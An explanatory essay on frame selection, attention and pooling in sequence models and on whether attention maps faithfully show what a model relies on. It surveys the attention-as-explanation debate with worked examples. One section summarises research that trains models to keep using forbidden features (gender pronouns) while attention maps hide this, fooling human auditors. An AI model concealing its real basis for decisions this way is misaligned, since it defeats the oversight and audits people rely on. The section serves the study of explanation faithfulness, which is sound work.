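# Learned frame selection, attention and pooling: how to find out what a sequence model relies on

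## How sequence models choose what to look at, and what it means to rely on something

A sequence model is a machine-learning model that produces an answer from a series of elements, called observations. These may be the words of a review, the frames of a video, or the small square patches that make up a scanned microscope slide.

Few sequence models treat all their observations equally. Some discard most of the input before the main computation starts, while others keep everything but give some observations far more weight than the rest. The selector is the part of the system that scores observations and determines which to pass on, and the predictor is the part that produces the answer from what it receives. A selection is easy to display, for example as a row of eight frames or a heat map over a sentence, but the display doesn't show what the predictor does with it. Without that information,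 we can't tell whether the selection explains the model's answer, though people often assume it does.

### Why models select

The need to select inputs is clearest in video. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *M-LLM Based Video Frame Selection for Efficient Video Understanding*, give the example of a three-minute video at 30 frames per second, which has 5,400 frames. LLaVA-NeXT-Video, one of the models they describe, uses 32 frames and turns each into 144 tokens, the vectors that a language model takes as input. That is 4,608 tokens, whereas all 5,400 frames would produce about 778,000.

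Long recordings contain too many frames for most predictors even when sampled at one frame per second. *FORGE* (2026), which presents a frame selector, estimates that the long videos in two standard benchmarks still have about 3,000 to 3,500 frames at that rate. The predictor is usually a multimodal language model, which accepts images as well as text, and *ProbFaS* (Zhang, Nautiyal and colleagues, 2026) puts its practical limit at a few dozen or a few hundred frames. That limit depends on memory, response time and the length of input the model can accept, and part of the computation grows with the square of the number of tokens.

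The default is uniform sampling, which takes frames at equal intervals whatever they show. Sampling 32 frames from a three-minute video gives one frame about every six seconds, so a two-second action can fall between frames.

### From candidate frames to an answer

The process starts with n candidate observations, often one frame per second of video. The selector gives each candidate i a score sᵢ, in most recent systems after reading the question as well. Hard selection then keeps k candidates and drops the others. Its simplest form is top-k selection:

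I = the set of k candidates with the largest total score, Σ sᵢ over i in I

The ideal selection is the set of k frames that makes the correct answer most probable. The system can't compute this set directly, because the correct answer is unknown when it is in use and there are too many sets to try. There are about 1.4 trillion ways to choose 8 frames from 128. So the system scores each frame separately and uses the score as a proxy for the frame's usefulness.

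Top-k selection has a known weakness. Neighbouring frames look alike and get similar scores, so it can take all its frames from one moment. Hu and colleagues pick the highest-scoring frame, exclude its neighbours within n/4k positions, and repeat. *Adaptive Keyframe Sampling for Long Video Understanding* (Tang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) adds a timeline-coverage term to the sum of frame scores. The method is the same as top-k when coverage has no weight, and becomes uniform sampling when coverage has all the weight and every frame has the same score.

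Next, a network called the encoder converts each surviving frame into vectors. Hard selection normally happens before this step because it saves the most work there. *Why Is Video Still So Expensive?* (Steunou, Tevissen and El Yacoubi, 2026) points out that no later stage can recover a discarded frame.

Soft selection keeps all the observations and gives them unequal weights. It usually works on encoded vectors h₁ to hₙ, so the encoder has to process everything first. Brauwers and Frasincar (2022), in *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning*, describe the general form. The model compares a query vector, which represents what it needs at that point, with a key vector for each observation, and gets a score eᵢ. A function called softmax turns the scores into attention weights between 0 and 1 that add up to 1:

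aᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / (exp(e₁) + exp(e₂) + … + exp(eₙ))

The weights then produce an average of the observations' vectors:

z = Σ aᵢhᵢ = a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + aₙhₙ

If frames 4 and 5 in a sequence of ten each have a score of 2 and the other eight have a score of 0, softmax gives frames 4 and 5 a weight of about 0.32 each and every other frame about 0.04. No frame gets a weight of zero, because the exponential is never zero.

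Pooling reduces a sequence of vectors to one vector, for example by taking a weighted average. Mean pooling sets every weight to 1/n. Max pooling takes the largest value in each coordinate, and some language models use the vector at the last position. *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (Ilse, Tomczak and Welling, 2018) introduced a learned form of weighted average for problems where only the whole collection has a label, such as a tissue slide marked malignant with no indication of where. A small network computes each patch's score from that patch's vector, and a classifier predicts the diagnosis from z. A video language model usually doesn't compute a single z for the clip. The frame tokens enter the model side by side, and its layers repeatedly take weighted averages of this kind before it produces an answer.

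Ilse and colleagues hoped that high weights would fall on the patches responsible for the label, so that a doctor could see where to look. Brauwers and Frasincar go further and call each weight a direct indication of importance. Researchers have disputed that reading since 2019 and, according to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023), have not settled the question.

### Where selectors come from

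The simplest selectors need no training of their own. They use an image-text model such as CLIP or BLIP, which already scores how well a picture matches a sentence, to score each frame against the question. Tang and colleagues do this with BLIP at one frame per second. *CREST* (2026) explains that selectors use this match as a proxy because no labels exist for how useful each frame is.

A frame's similarity to the question can be a poor proxy for its relevance. In an example from *HFS* (2025), the task is to identify whether a television in a long first-person video is running. Top-k selection by similarity finds the television but returns a frame in which it is off, because the similarity score reflects the object's presence but not its change of state. *KFS-Bench* (2025) gives the example of a question about which sequence of scenes is correct. The question names almost nothing visible,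 so there is little to match against the frames.

Another route is to train a selector on labels from stronger models. Hu and colleagues had no dataset of frame importance, so they made one. They showed a multimodal model each of 128 frames separately, asked it to explain whether the frame helps answer the question, and then took the probabilities of "True" and "False". The frame's score is p(True) / (p(True) + p(False)). Scoring frames separately cannot handle a question like what a man did after picking up his hat, because a single frame does not show what came before it. So they also captioned all the frames, gave the captions to a text-only language model, and had it list the most helpful frames. They averaged the scores from the two methods to get the training target for a small selector. The predictor that later answers the question is not used to make these labels.

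Reinforcement learning brings the predictor in. Chang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *From Label Priors to Task Evidence*, first train a selector on frames that people marked as important. Then they let it draw k frames one at a time, each with probability proportional to exp(sᵢ) among the frames still left, and pass the set to a predictor whose parameters stay fixed. The reward for a set I is

R(I) = log P(correct answer | frames in I, question)

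Training draws several sets of frames for each question, compares each set's reward with the group's average, and adjusts the selector towards the sets that did better. A penalty keeps the selector close to the version trained on human labels. *K-frames* (2025) also takes its reward from the output of a frozen predictor, while *ReFoCUS* (2025) uses a separate reward model that tries to answer the question from the chosen frames. *Select Less, Reason More* (2025) rewards both correct answers and overlap with annotated key frames.

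The source of a frame selector's training signal affects how accurately the predictor answers. Chang and colleagues compared selectors on the same predictor, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with eight frames per video from the Video-MME benchmark. Accuracy was 54.7% with image-text similarity, 58.5% with human labels and 61.5% with the answer-likelihood reward. Reinforcement learning with a reward based on the labels gave 58.3%, so the gain seems to come from basing the reward on the predictor and not from the extra training. With 32 frames the gaps shrink (61.1%, 63.6% and 65.2%, in the same order).

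A reward of this kind favours any frame that raises the probability of the correct answer. The frame might show the event in question, or it might contain a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the data but isn't what the task is about. Chang and colleagues found that a selector trained against one predictor worked about as well for another, which suggests that it had not merely learned one model's quirks. However, two predictors trained on similar data could easily share a shortcut.

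### Reliance, faithfulness and plausibility

A model relies on a piece of information if its output changes when that information changes. We can test this by changing the input or the model's computation and checking whether the output changes.

An explanation is faithful if it agrees with what the model relies on. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) describe faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, and distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. In their example, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge will trust a false account of how the model reached its prediction, which may be worse than having no account.

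Two of Jacovi and Goldberg's rules are important for frame selection. People's opinions of an explanation cannot test its faithfulness, because anyone who knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Human labels of the right evidence cannot test it either, because they mark what the model should have used, which may differ from what it did use. Jacovi and Goldberg also imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. The highlights would help users make better decisions, even though none of them would correctly describe how the model reached its answer.

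Evidence is necessary if the model loses its answer without it, and sufficient if the model can give the answer from it alone. Jacovi and Goldberg take the corresponding measurements from earlier work. Comprehensiveness measures how much the output changes when the highest-ranked features are removed, and sufficiency measures how the model responds when it gets only those features. Both are matters of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg want faithfulness judged by degree too, because an explanation simplifies the model and will be wrong about some inputs.

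### Three claims about a set of selected frames

Someone who shows eight selected frames beside an answer may be claiming that the frames look relevant to a person, that they help the predictor, or that the predictor's answer depends on them. People commonly treat these claims as interchangeable, but evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

It is easiest to check whether the selected frames look relevant. One can inspect them or count how many fall within stretches that annotators marked. *FORGE* reports that its selector does better on such a count than its competitors. By Jacovi and Goldberg's rule about human labels, such a result concerns plausibility.

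Whether a frame helps has to be judged by the predictor's performance. Zhang and colleagues defined a frame's usefulness as the probability that the predictor, Qwen3-VL-8B, gives to the correct option when it sees that frame alone. They then ranked the frames of each Video-MME video by image-text similarity and compared this ranking with the ranking by usefulness. The median rank correlation was between 0.06 and 0.08, depending on the image-text model, and the correlation was negative on 41% to 44% of the questions. Asking the predictor whether a frame helps, yes or no, gave a higher but still low correlation of 0.17. I would not put too much weight on the exact figures, since many questions need several frames together, which a single-frame measure does not capture. The accuracy figures are easier to interpret. When the predictor saw only the top-ranked frame, it got 50.9% to 54.4% of questions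 right if the frame was chosen by similarity, and 60.1% if it was chosen by the predictor's own yes/no judgement.

The model answered 42.4% of the questions correctly with no image at all. A correct answer given alongside relevant-looking frames may therefore not depend on them, and testing whether it does requires comparing the answers with and without the frames. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the question is how much a shopper saves with a promo code. One similarity-based selector chose a frame of the checkout page from a second before the code took effect, when the page still showed the full price. Most people would call that frame relevant, but the predictor gave the same wrong answer, 4,950 rubles, with the frame and without it.

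A model can also rely on frames that do not help it, including frames that push it toward a wrong answer. When Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose frames that raised the probability of a wrong option, the predictor picked that option on 24.2% of questions, compared with 10.6% with frames chosen by similarity.

### A ten-frame clip

An invented example helps keep these ideas distinct. A model classifies ten-frame clips by whether a person opens a box. In the clips where someone does, it happens in frames 4 and 5. Those clips all happen to come from one studio, which puts its logo in frame 1. The clips with no opening come from elsewhere and have no logo.

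Suppose the model can detect both the box and the logo. Four rules then fit the data perfectly. The table shows each rule's answer for every combination of box and logo.

| The model answers "yes" if it finds | Box and logo | Box only | Logo only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the box opening | yes | yes | no | no |
| the logo | yes | no | yes | no |
| both | yes | no | no | no |
| at least one of them | yes | yes | yes | no |

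Every clip in the dataset belongs in the "box and logo" column or the "neither" column. In both columns, all four rules match the label, so each model scores 100%. A larger test set from the same sources would not tell the models apart. Only clips in the two middle columns can do that, and someone has to make those by editing.

For the model that reads the box, the opening is both necessary and sufficient, and the logo is neither. For the model that requires both cues, each is necessary but not sufficient. For the model that accepts at least one, each cue is sufficient but not necessary, so deleting either one alone doesn't change the prediction, and a careless tester would conclude that the model uses neither. Jacovi and Goldberg find that many tests of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. In this example, that assumption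 can hold only if "predictions" includes predictions on edited clips.

Suppose we add a selector that keeps three frames. If it keeps frames 1, 4 and 5, a viewer sees the box opening and approves of the selection, and all four predictors still answer correctly. If it keeps frames 4, 5 and 6, the viewer approves just as much, but the predictor that uses the logo answers "no" for every clip. A selector rewarded for that predictor's correct answers would learn to keep frame 1 and would get no extra reward for keeping frames 4 and 5. Its selection would look absurd to the viewer but would accurately show what the predictor uses.

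Soft selection also leaves open what the model relies on. If frames 4 and 5 each have a weight of 0.32 and frame 1 has 0.04, as in the earlier calculation, the heat map highlights the box. A predictor can still detect the logo from frame 1's small contribution, provided nothing else in the sum resembles it.

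## Whether a large attention weight means a large influence

Reading an attention map as an explanation requires two premises. The first is that the output depends on the weights, because they enter the computation. The second is that an observation with a larger weight contributes more to the output. From these, one concludes that the most heavily weighted observations explain the output.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, rejected the conclusion that a large attention weight means a large influence for common text models. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the evidence did not refute it. Most of the experiments in the dispute used LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text word by word and carry information forward. Transformers have since replaced LSTMs in most uses, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest,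 but the same question arises for any model that averages vectors.

### Whether the weights matter at all

Attention weights enter the computation through the formula z = Σ aᵢhᵢ, but a model may not need them. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained one LSTM classifier with learned attention and another with every weight fixed at 1/n. They compared F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalise both missed cases and false alarms. On hospital discharge notes, fixing the weights lowered the score from 0.775 to 0.706 for detecting diabetes, and from 0.938 to 0.899 for telling chronic from acute anaemia. On two collections of news texts, the score fell by less than 0.01.

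Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped the news texts from the rest of their study because they saw no point in looking for explanations in weights that the model didn't need. This is a sensible first check, but equal scores don't prove that the original model ignores its weights, because the model with fixed weights may have learned another way to do the task.

### A small weight on a strong vector

The premise about contributions is in more trouble, because the weight is only one factor in the product aᵢhᵢ. Take the ten-frame clip again, and suppose that a linear classifier reads the pooled vector. The score for "opens a box" is then w·z, where w is a fixed list of learned numbers, and it splits into one part per frame:

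s = w·z = Σ aᵢgᵢ, where gᵢ = w·hᵢ

Here gᵢ is what frame i adds to the score per unit of weight. Suppose frame 4, which shows the box, has a weight of 0.8 and adds 0.1 per unit, while frame 1, which shows the logo, has a weight of 0.1 and adds 4 per unit. Frame 4 then contributes 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, and frame 1 contributes 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. The logo frame contributes five times as much as the box frame, although its weight is only an eighth as large.

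Removing a frame gives a different picture again. Let the other eight frames share the remaining weight of 0.1 and add nothing, so that the score is 0.48. If we set frame 1's weight to zero and rescale the others to add up to 1, the score drops to about 0.09. If we do the same to frame 4, the score rises to 2, because frame 1's weight grows from 0.1 to 0.5. In general, removing frame i in this way lowers the score by

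aᵢ(gᵢ − s) / (1 − aᵢ)

The direction of the change depends on whether frame i adds more per unit of weight than s, the weighted average over all frames. A large weight enlarges the effect but does not make it positive. By this test, frame 4 has a large influence, and it lowers the score.

The split into contributions is exact only when a linear classifier is applied directly to the average. A transformer computes many such averages in each layer, in parallel units called heads, and applies other operations between one layer's averages and the next.

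### Weighing by the length of the vector

An attention head in a transformer turns each input vector xⱼ into a new vector f(xⱼ), then adds up the new vectors with weights αⱼ. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) proposed measuring the length of each weighted vector, ‖αⱼf(xⱼ)‖, instead of the weight alone. By this measure, an observation with a large weight counts for almost nothing if its new vector is near zero.

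They tested this on BERT, a transformer that learns by filling in missing words, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier researchers had found that many of BERT's heads put very large weights on the separator token, a marker between paragraphs that has no content of its own, yet changing those weights did not change the predictions. The vector lengths explain why. On separator tokens, weight and length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the vectors were short where the weights were large, and the two largely cancelled. On ordinary words the correlation was −0.06. Rarer words also had longer vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75 between rarity and length), but the weights were unrelated to word frequency.

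Kobayashi and colleagues then used attention in a German-to-English translation model to guess which German word matched each English one. Measured against human alignments, the error rate in the best layer was 29.8% with the weights and 25.0% with the corrected measure. This improvement is weaker evidence than the cancellation, because human alignments show what the model ought to use rather than what it does use. The correction was also not always dependable. Picking the layer with the largest corrected values gave an error of 25.0% when the match was with the English word just read, but 83.0% when it was with the word about to be produced.

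A vector's length also leaves out its direction. A long frame vector at right angles to w adds nothing to the score, and one that points away from w lowers it. Two long vectors can also cancel each other. The correction covers only the attention step, and Kobayashi and colleagues left the rest of the network to future work. Attention rollout and relevance propagation are attempts to follow contributions through all the layers.

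### Checking the weights against other measures

Jain and Wallace tested the premise about contributions by comparing attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes for a tiny change in the word's input, and the change in output after deleting the word. For each measure, they ranked the words of each text by attention and by that measure, then computed Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite orders. A τ of 0.4 means that 70% of pairs are in the same order.

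Across classification, question answering and inference tasks, the average τ for LSTMs ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 between attention and gradients, and from 0.05 to 0.44 between attention and deletion. When Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately, agreement with gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. They suspected that the LSTM caused the lower agreement because it mixes information between words before attention weighs them.

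Kendall's τ counts every pair of words, so the arbitrary ordering of hundreds of irrelevant words in a long text can lower it. Jain and Wallace conceded this, but pointed out that the same noise should also lower the agreement between gradients and deletion, which was much higher than the agreement with attention on nearly every dataset. Wiegreffe and Pinter found this part of the paper convincing.

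Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used an easier test. They checked only whether the weights rank the vectors entering the attention layer by their influence on the output, regardless of how the encoder produced those vectors. In trained classifiers for topics and product or film ratings, they set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest, and reran the final layer. Removing the most heavily weighted item nearly always changed the output more than removing a random one, but in the great majority of cases it did not change the decision.

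So they removed items in ranked order, starting from the top, until the decision flipped. A good ranking should flip it after few removals. They compared the attention ranking with a random ranking, a ranking by gradient, and a ranking by gradient times attention weight. The gradient is taken with respect to each attention weight, so it corresponds to gᵢ in the clip example, and the product corresponds to the contribution aᵢgᵢ.

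Removing items in order of attention often changed the decision sooner than removing them in random order, but often later than removing them in order of gradient. In 10 of the 16 models that had an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than attention on more than half of the test texts. In all 16, the gradient ranking was faster on at least 1.6 times as many texts as attention was. Some models' decisions didn't change until most of the items were gone, so even a perfect ranking would have given an unwieldy explanation. Decisions changed much sooner in models without an encoder, and for these models attention did about as well as the gradient or better.

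A shorter list that flips the decision is enough to show that the attention ranking put less important items first, so Serrano and Smith did not have to assume that the gradient ranking was correct. They concluded that attention is a noisy predictor of importance, so the premise about contributions is a tendency with many exceptions.

### Different weights, same answer

The better-known half of Jain and Wallace's paper tests the argument's conclusion that the model answers as it does because it attended to certain words. If so, attending to other words should change the answer. They kept the encoded vectors fixed, shuffled the weights among the words 100 times, and recorded the median change in output. For many texts it was small, even when one word had held most of the weight.

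"Attention is not Explanation" searched for adversarial attention, which is a set of weights that differs as much as possible from the original set but leaves the prediction almost unchanged (within 0.01 for classification). It measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights with no overlap. The search often found weights with a divergence close to that maximum. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the alternative weights emphasised "was", but the predicted probability of a positive review was 0.01 with both.

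Positive diabetes cases were an exception. A few words in the notes revealed the diagnosis, and moving attention off them changed the prediction.

Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the network that computes them and chosen new ones separately for each text, which no trained model had produced. A long text gave them hundreds of numbers to adjust. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention might offer one explanation among several. In the ten-frame clip, for example, moving the weight between the box and the logo doesn't change the answer of the model that accepts either, and both maps show sufficient evidence. Jain and Wallace had anticipated such cases and held that the model should highlight all the evidence.

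To meet their own standard, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a whole second model to copy the first model's predictions while keeping its attention as different as possible. The loss for each text was

L = (difference in predictions) − λ × (difference in attention)

where λ sets how much the difference in attention counts. This worked, within limits. On film reviews the second model reached a divergence of 0.615 with an F1 score of 0.905, against 0.902 for the original. On the diabetes notes it kept the original score of 0.775 at a divergence of 0.409, but at 0.646 the score was down to 0.690. Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that such models should worry anyone who wants one true reading from attention.

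They also tested whether the original weights contain information that the adversarial ones lack. They took a simple network that processes each word without its neighbours, gave it frozen attention weights from outside, and trained its other parameters. The table gives the network's F1 scores on the two hospital tasks and two sets of film reviews (SST and IMDb).

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
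|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simple network more than the weights it learned for itself. The adversarial weights did badly on every dataset except anaemia, where they had stayed closer to the originals. So ordinary attention picks out words useful for the task, but the simple network's success doesn't show whether the LSTM's own output depends on those words.

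The trained adversary has a similar limitation in the other direction, because it is a different model. Two models can make the same predictions in different ways, and each model's attention map can be accurate for that model. The method also doesn't work on every task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to extend it to question answering and inference but did not get different attention on those tasks.

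A more recent definition helps clarify the disagreement. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls an attribution faithful if its scores predict the effects of a stated set of interventions within a stated tolerance, and if the model's training prepared it for the altered states that those interventions produce. Weights constructed separately for each text fail the training requirement, which is close to Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection. Serrano and Smith rescaled the remaining weights for a related reason, to keep the pooled vector from shrinking in a way that did not occur in training. The adversarial result still supports a modest claim, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) makes in its review of the debate, that the output does not uniquely determine the attention weights.

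### Training a model to hide what it uses

If small weights can carry large contributions, someone could arrange this on purpose. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to put little attention on words that they still needed. They named a set of forbidden words for each task and added a penalty to the training loss:

R = −λ log(1 − A)

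A is the total attention on the forbidden words. The penalty is zero when A is zero and grows without limit as A approaches 1.

In the cleanest test, the model had to label Wikipedia biographies as female or male. The labels were based only on the pronouns, which were the forbidden words.

| Model | Accuracy without pronouns | Ordinary accuracy | Ordinary attention on pronouns | Accuracy with penalty | Attention on pronouns with penalty |
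|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors only | 66.8% | 100% | 99.2% | 99.4% | 3.4% |
| LSTM | 63.3% | 100% | 96.8% | 100% | under 0.000001% |
| BERT | 72.8% | 100% | 80.8% | 99.9% | under 0.001% |

No model could get near 100% accuracy without the pronouns, so the penalised models must still have been using them. Pruthi and colleagues found two ways the models did this. When the researchers set the pronouns' weights to exactly zero in the trained LSTM, it still labelled over 99% of the biographies correctly, because the recurrent layer had already passed the information to neighbouring words. The model with only word vectors can't pass information between words, and its accuracy fell to about 50% in the same test. It had made the pronouns' vectors much longer during training, so a small weight was enough, as with the logo in frame 1.

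The method sometimes reduced accuracy. On a sentiment task where the forbidden words made up the whole review and the permitted words were an unrelated sentence, the LSTM's accuracy fell from 76.9% to 60.6%, while BERT's stayed at about 91%.

Pruthi and colleagues also tested whether the maps fool people. They trained a classifier to distinguish surgeons from other physicians, using data in which gender was a strong cue, and showed its attention maps to three graduate students. With ordinary attention, the students judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions. With the penalised model, they judged that it had influenced none, although the model's accuracy was about the same. They rated the penalised model's maps 2.67 out of 4 for trustworthiness, compared with 3.00 for the ordinary ones. Maps from a Wiegreffe and Pinter adversary also hid gender, but the students rated them only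 1.00 because most of the weight was on a single uninformative word.

Three students is a tiny sample, and the result depends on a developer setting out to deceive. With ordinary training, the same models put most of their attention on the pronouns, as they should. But an auditor who sees only an attention map cannot tell which kind of training produced it, so a map with no weight on a forbidden feature is not evidence that the model ignores that feature.

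### Whether the weight gets the sign right

An attention weight is never negative, so it cannot show that an observation counts against the answer. People tend to assume that a bright region of an attention map supports the answer. In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) measured how often that assumption is wrong.

Their test takes the observation x* with the largest explanation score in absolute value, removes it, and records the change in the model's confidence in its original answer:

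ΔC = confidence with x* − confidence without x*

A positive ΔC means that x* supported the answer. A violation is a case in which the explanation score and ΔC have opposite signs. Raw attention weights are all positive, so their violation rate is the share of cases in which the top-weighted observation counted against the answer.

That share was 31% on Yelp reviews, 28% on news topics and 40% on questions about images. When Liu and colleagues multiplied each weight by its gradient, the shares fell to 2%, 3% and 6%. Using only the gradient's sign gave 16%, 18% and 27%, and using only its size gave 15%, 7% and 25%, so both parts help, but less than the full gradient. The vector-length correction did not help, as expected of a measure without direction. On two of the image models it failed in about 40% of cases, like the raw weights.

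The removal formula for the clip shows one way a violation can arise. Frame 4 has most of the weight but adds less per unit of weight than the average frame, so removing it raises the score. Liu and colleagues found violations in all nine explanation methods they tested, and found more as they added layers. Standard faithfulness scores did not detect the violations, because those scores average over many observations and the error is often in the top one.

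One could fairly object that the test judges attention weights on the sign of a region's influence, which they were never meant to show. But this doesn't justify a caption saying that the model answered "donut" because of the highlighted region. Removing part of an input can also itself disturb a model. Liu and colleagues averaged over three ways of removing it, which reduces this problem but doesn't resolve it.

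### Results on transformers from 2025 and 2026

*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) points out that the 2019 studies mostly concerned models that encode a text and classify it. Recent work on transformers has mostly found the same gap between attention weight and influence.

*Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) gives the clearest example of attention and influence differing. It examines a small transformer trained on a problem in number theory. The input is a numbered series of coefficients, so each position has a known meaning. Positions 11 and 13 received the most attention across the layers. The researchers measured influence with activation patching, which replaces the model's internal values at one position and measures the change in output. Position 31 had the largest effect, though its attention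 in the head they report was below 0.01. Position 13 came second, and position 11 was not in the top ten. Attention was concentrated on prime-numbered positions, which did matter most, but it did not show which primes had the most influence.

*Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result from a smaller experiment on text generation. It compares five kinds of message inserted into a language model's context. The kind that received the most attention had no effect on the model's behaviour, and the only kind that had an effect received less. The attention figures come from 36 matched cases and are averaged over the heads of a single layer, so the result might differ at another layer.

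Models that generate text also put large weights on tokens that carry little information, similar to the weights on empty tokens that Kobayashi and colleagues explained in BERT. In an attention sink, every position attends to the first token, whatever that token is. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) ranks the heads of the Pythia language models by how much disabling each one changes the probability of the correct token. Many heads near the top behaved as sinks, especially early in training, and the researchers had to discard them to find heads that had learned to attend to anything else. A head can evidently affect the answer a good deal even when nearly all its attention goes to the first token. Conversely, the review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes older experiments in which heads with high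 weights on adjacent words were among the least important.

Some researchers still defend attention weights as explanations, but they now make weaker claims. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) accepts that the weights do not directly determine contributions to the output, but argues that they carry explanatory information. It uses them in computing Shapley values, which credit each token with the average value it adds across all possible orders of adding the tokens. According to the paper, this is justified when the aim is to be faithful to the architecture, which is a narrower aim than finding what the answer depends on.

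There is also evidence that attention correlates with behaviour in large models, at least on average. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase* (2026) gave ten language models a false claim that the user professes to believe, and asked whether the user believes it. All ten models put a larger share of their attention on the claim when they answered wrongly, and the difference was statistically significant in nine. The difference remained after controlling for the claim's length. Attention to the claim might cause the errors, or something about the harder questions might produce both. To find out which, researchers would need to shift attention away from the claim and check whether the errors become rarer.

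## What pooling hides

A classifier that follows a pooling layer receives a single vector, z, so it gives the same answer for any two clips that produce the same z, however much the clips differ. Whatever pooling discards can no longer affect the answer, but a heatmap beside the answer may still show it. The heatmap can also omit something the answer depends on.

### Five pooling methods

Mean pooling, z = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n, keeps how common each feature is but loses which features occurred in the same frame. Suppose each frame's vector has one coordinate for a hand and one for a box, and a clip has two frames. If one frame shows both and the other shows neither, the vectors are (1, 1) and (0, 0). If the hand and the box appear in separate frames, the vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The mean is (0.5, 0.5) in both cases.

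A heatmap of the weights is flat for every input, so it can't show which frames the model relies on. With a linear classifier, one can instead plot each frame's contribution, gᵢ/n. A classifier with several layers may respond to a combination of features from different frames, and then its output can't be split exactly into per-frame contributions.

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) uses covariance pooling, which keeps some of the lost information by averaging products of pairs of learned features. In the example, the product of the hand and box coordinates averages 0.5 in the first clip and 0 in the second.

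Max pooling, zₘ = max(h₁ₘ, h₂ₘ, …, hₙₘ) for each coordinate m, discards how often a feature occurred and which frame it came from. It gives (1, 1) for both of the two-frame clips. A heatmap can mark the frame that supplied each maximum, but it won't show that another frame had almost the same value and would supply the maximum if the marked one were removed.

A model can also score each observation separately and then take the maximum of the scores. Ilse and colleagues distinguish models that pool scores in this way from models that pool the vectors and then classify the result. The choice greatly affects what a maximum can express, as the tests with planted signals below show.

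Last-position pooling keeps only the last vector, z = hₙ. It works if the encoder has carried the relevant information into that vector, which recurrent networks, left-to-right language models and state-space video models can all do. A heatmap of the pooling weights shows a single bright cell in the last position, whatever the input contains.

Softmax pooling weights each observation by its own score for the class, sᵢ = w·hᵢ:

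output = Σ aᵢsᵢ, where aᵢ = exp(βsᵢ) / (exp(βs₁) + … + exp(βsₙ))

The constant β sets how sharply the weights rise with the score. At β = 0 the output is the mean score, and as β grows it approaches the maximum. An observation with a strongly negative score gets almost no weight, so most of the evidence against the class is lost. In the heatmap, such an observation is as dark as an irrelevant one.

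Learned attention pooling computes the weights with separate parameters. In Ilse and colleagues' version,

z = Σ aᵢhᵢ, where aᵢ is proportional to exp(u·tanh(Vhᵢ))

and the model learns the vector u and the matrix V. It can keep combinations that the mean loses. If all the weight goes to the frame with both hand and box, z is (1, 1), and if the weight is split between a hand frame and a box frame, z is (0.5, 0.5). What it discards depends on where the weights fall, and because the weights are separate from the content, a large weight need not mean a large contribution.

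All of these methods except last-position pooling ignore order. If the encoder processes each frame separately, a clip of someone opening a box and the same clip played backwards give the same z. Ilse and colleagues wanted this property because patches of tissue have no natural sequence. For video, the encoder has to put any information about order into the frame vectors before pooling.

### One event or five

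Suppose one coordinate of the frame vectors is 1 in frames that show an event and 0 in all others. The table gives the pooled value of that coordinate for two ten-frame clips.

| Pooling | One event frame | Five event frames |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Maximum | 1 | 1 |
| Attention, all weight on event frames | 1 | 1 |
| Attention, event frames score 2 and others 0 | 0.45 | 0.88 |

When attention is entirely on the event frames, the single event frame in the first clip has a weight of 1 and each of the five in the second has a weight of 0.2. Five times 0.2 is 1, so the pooled values are equal. A person can count the events in each heatmap, so the heatmaps seem to show the right evidence for a question about how often something happened, but the count doesn't reach the classifier.

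When attention is less concentrated, the pooled output keeps part of the count, because the other frames dilute one event more than they dilute five. So more of the count is lost here when the heatmap is sharp, even though a sharp heatmap usually looks more convincing than a blurred one.

The mean preserves the proportion of event frames but not the number. One event frame in ten and ten in a hundred both give 0.1. A plain sum would preserve the number, but Ilse and colleagues made the weights add up to 1 so that the result would not depend on how many patches an image has. An encoder that compares frames with one another can also count the events and store the count in the frame vectors, and the count then passes through any of these pooling methods.

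### When the encoder mixes the frames

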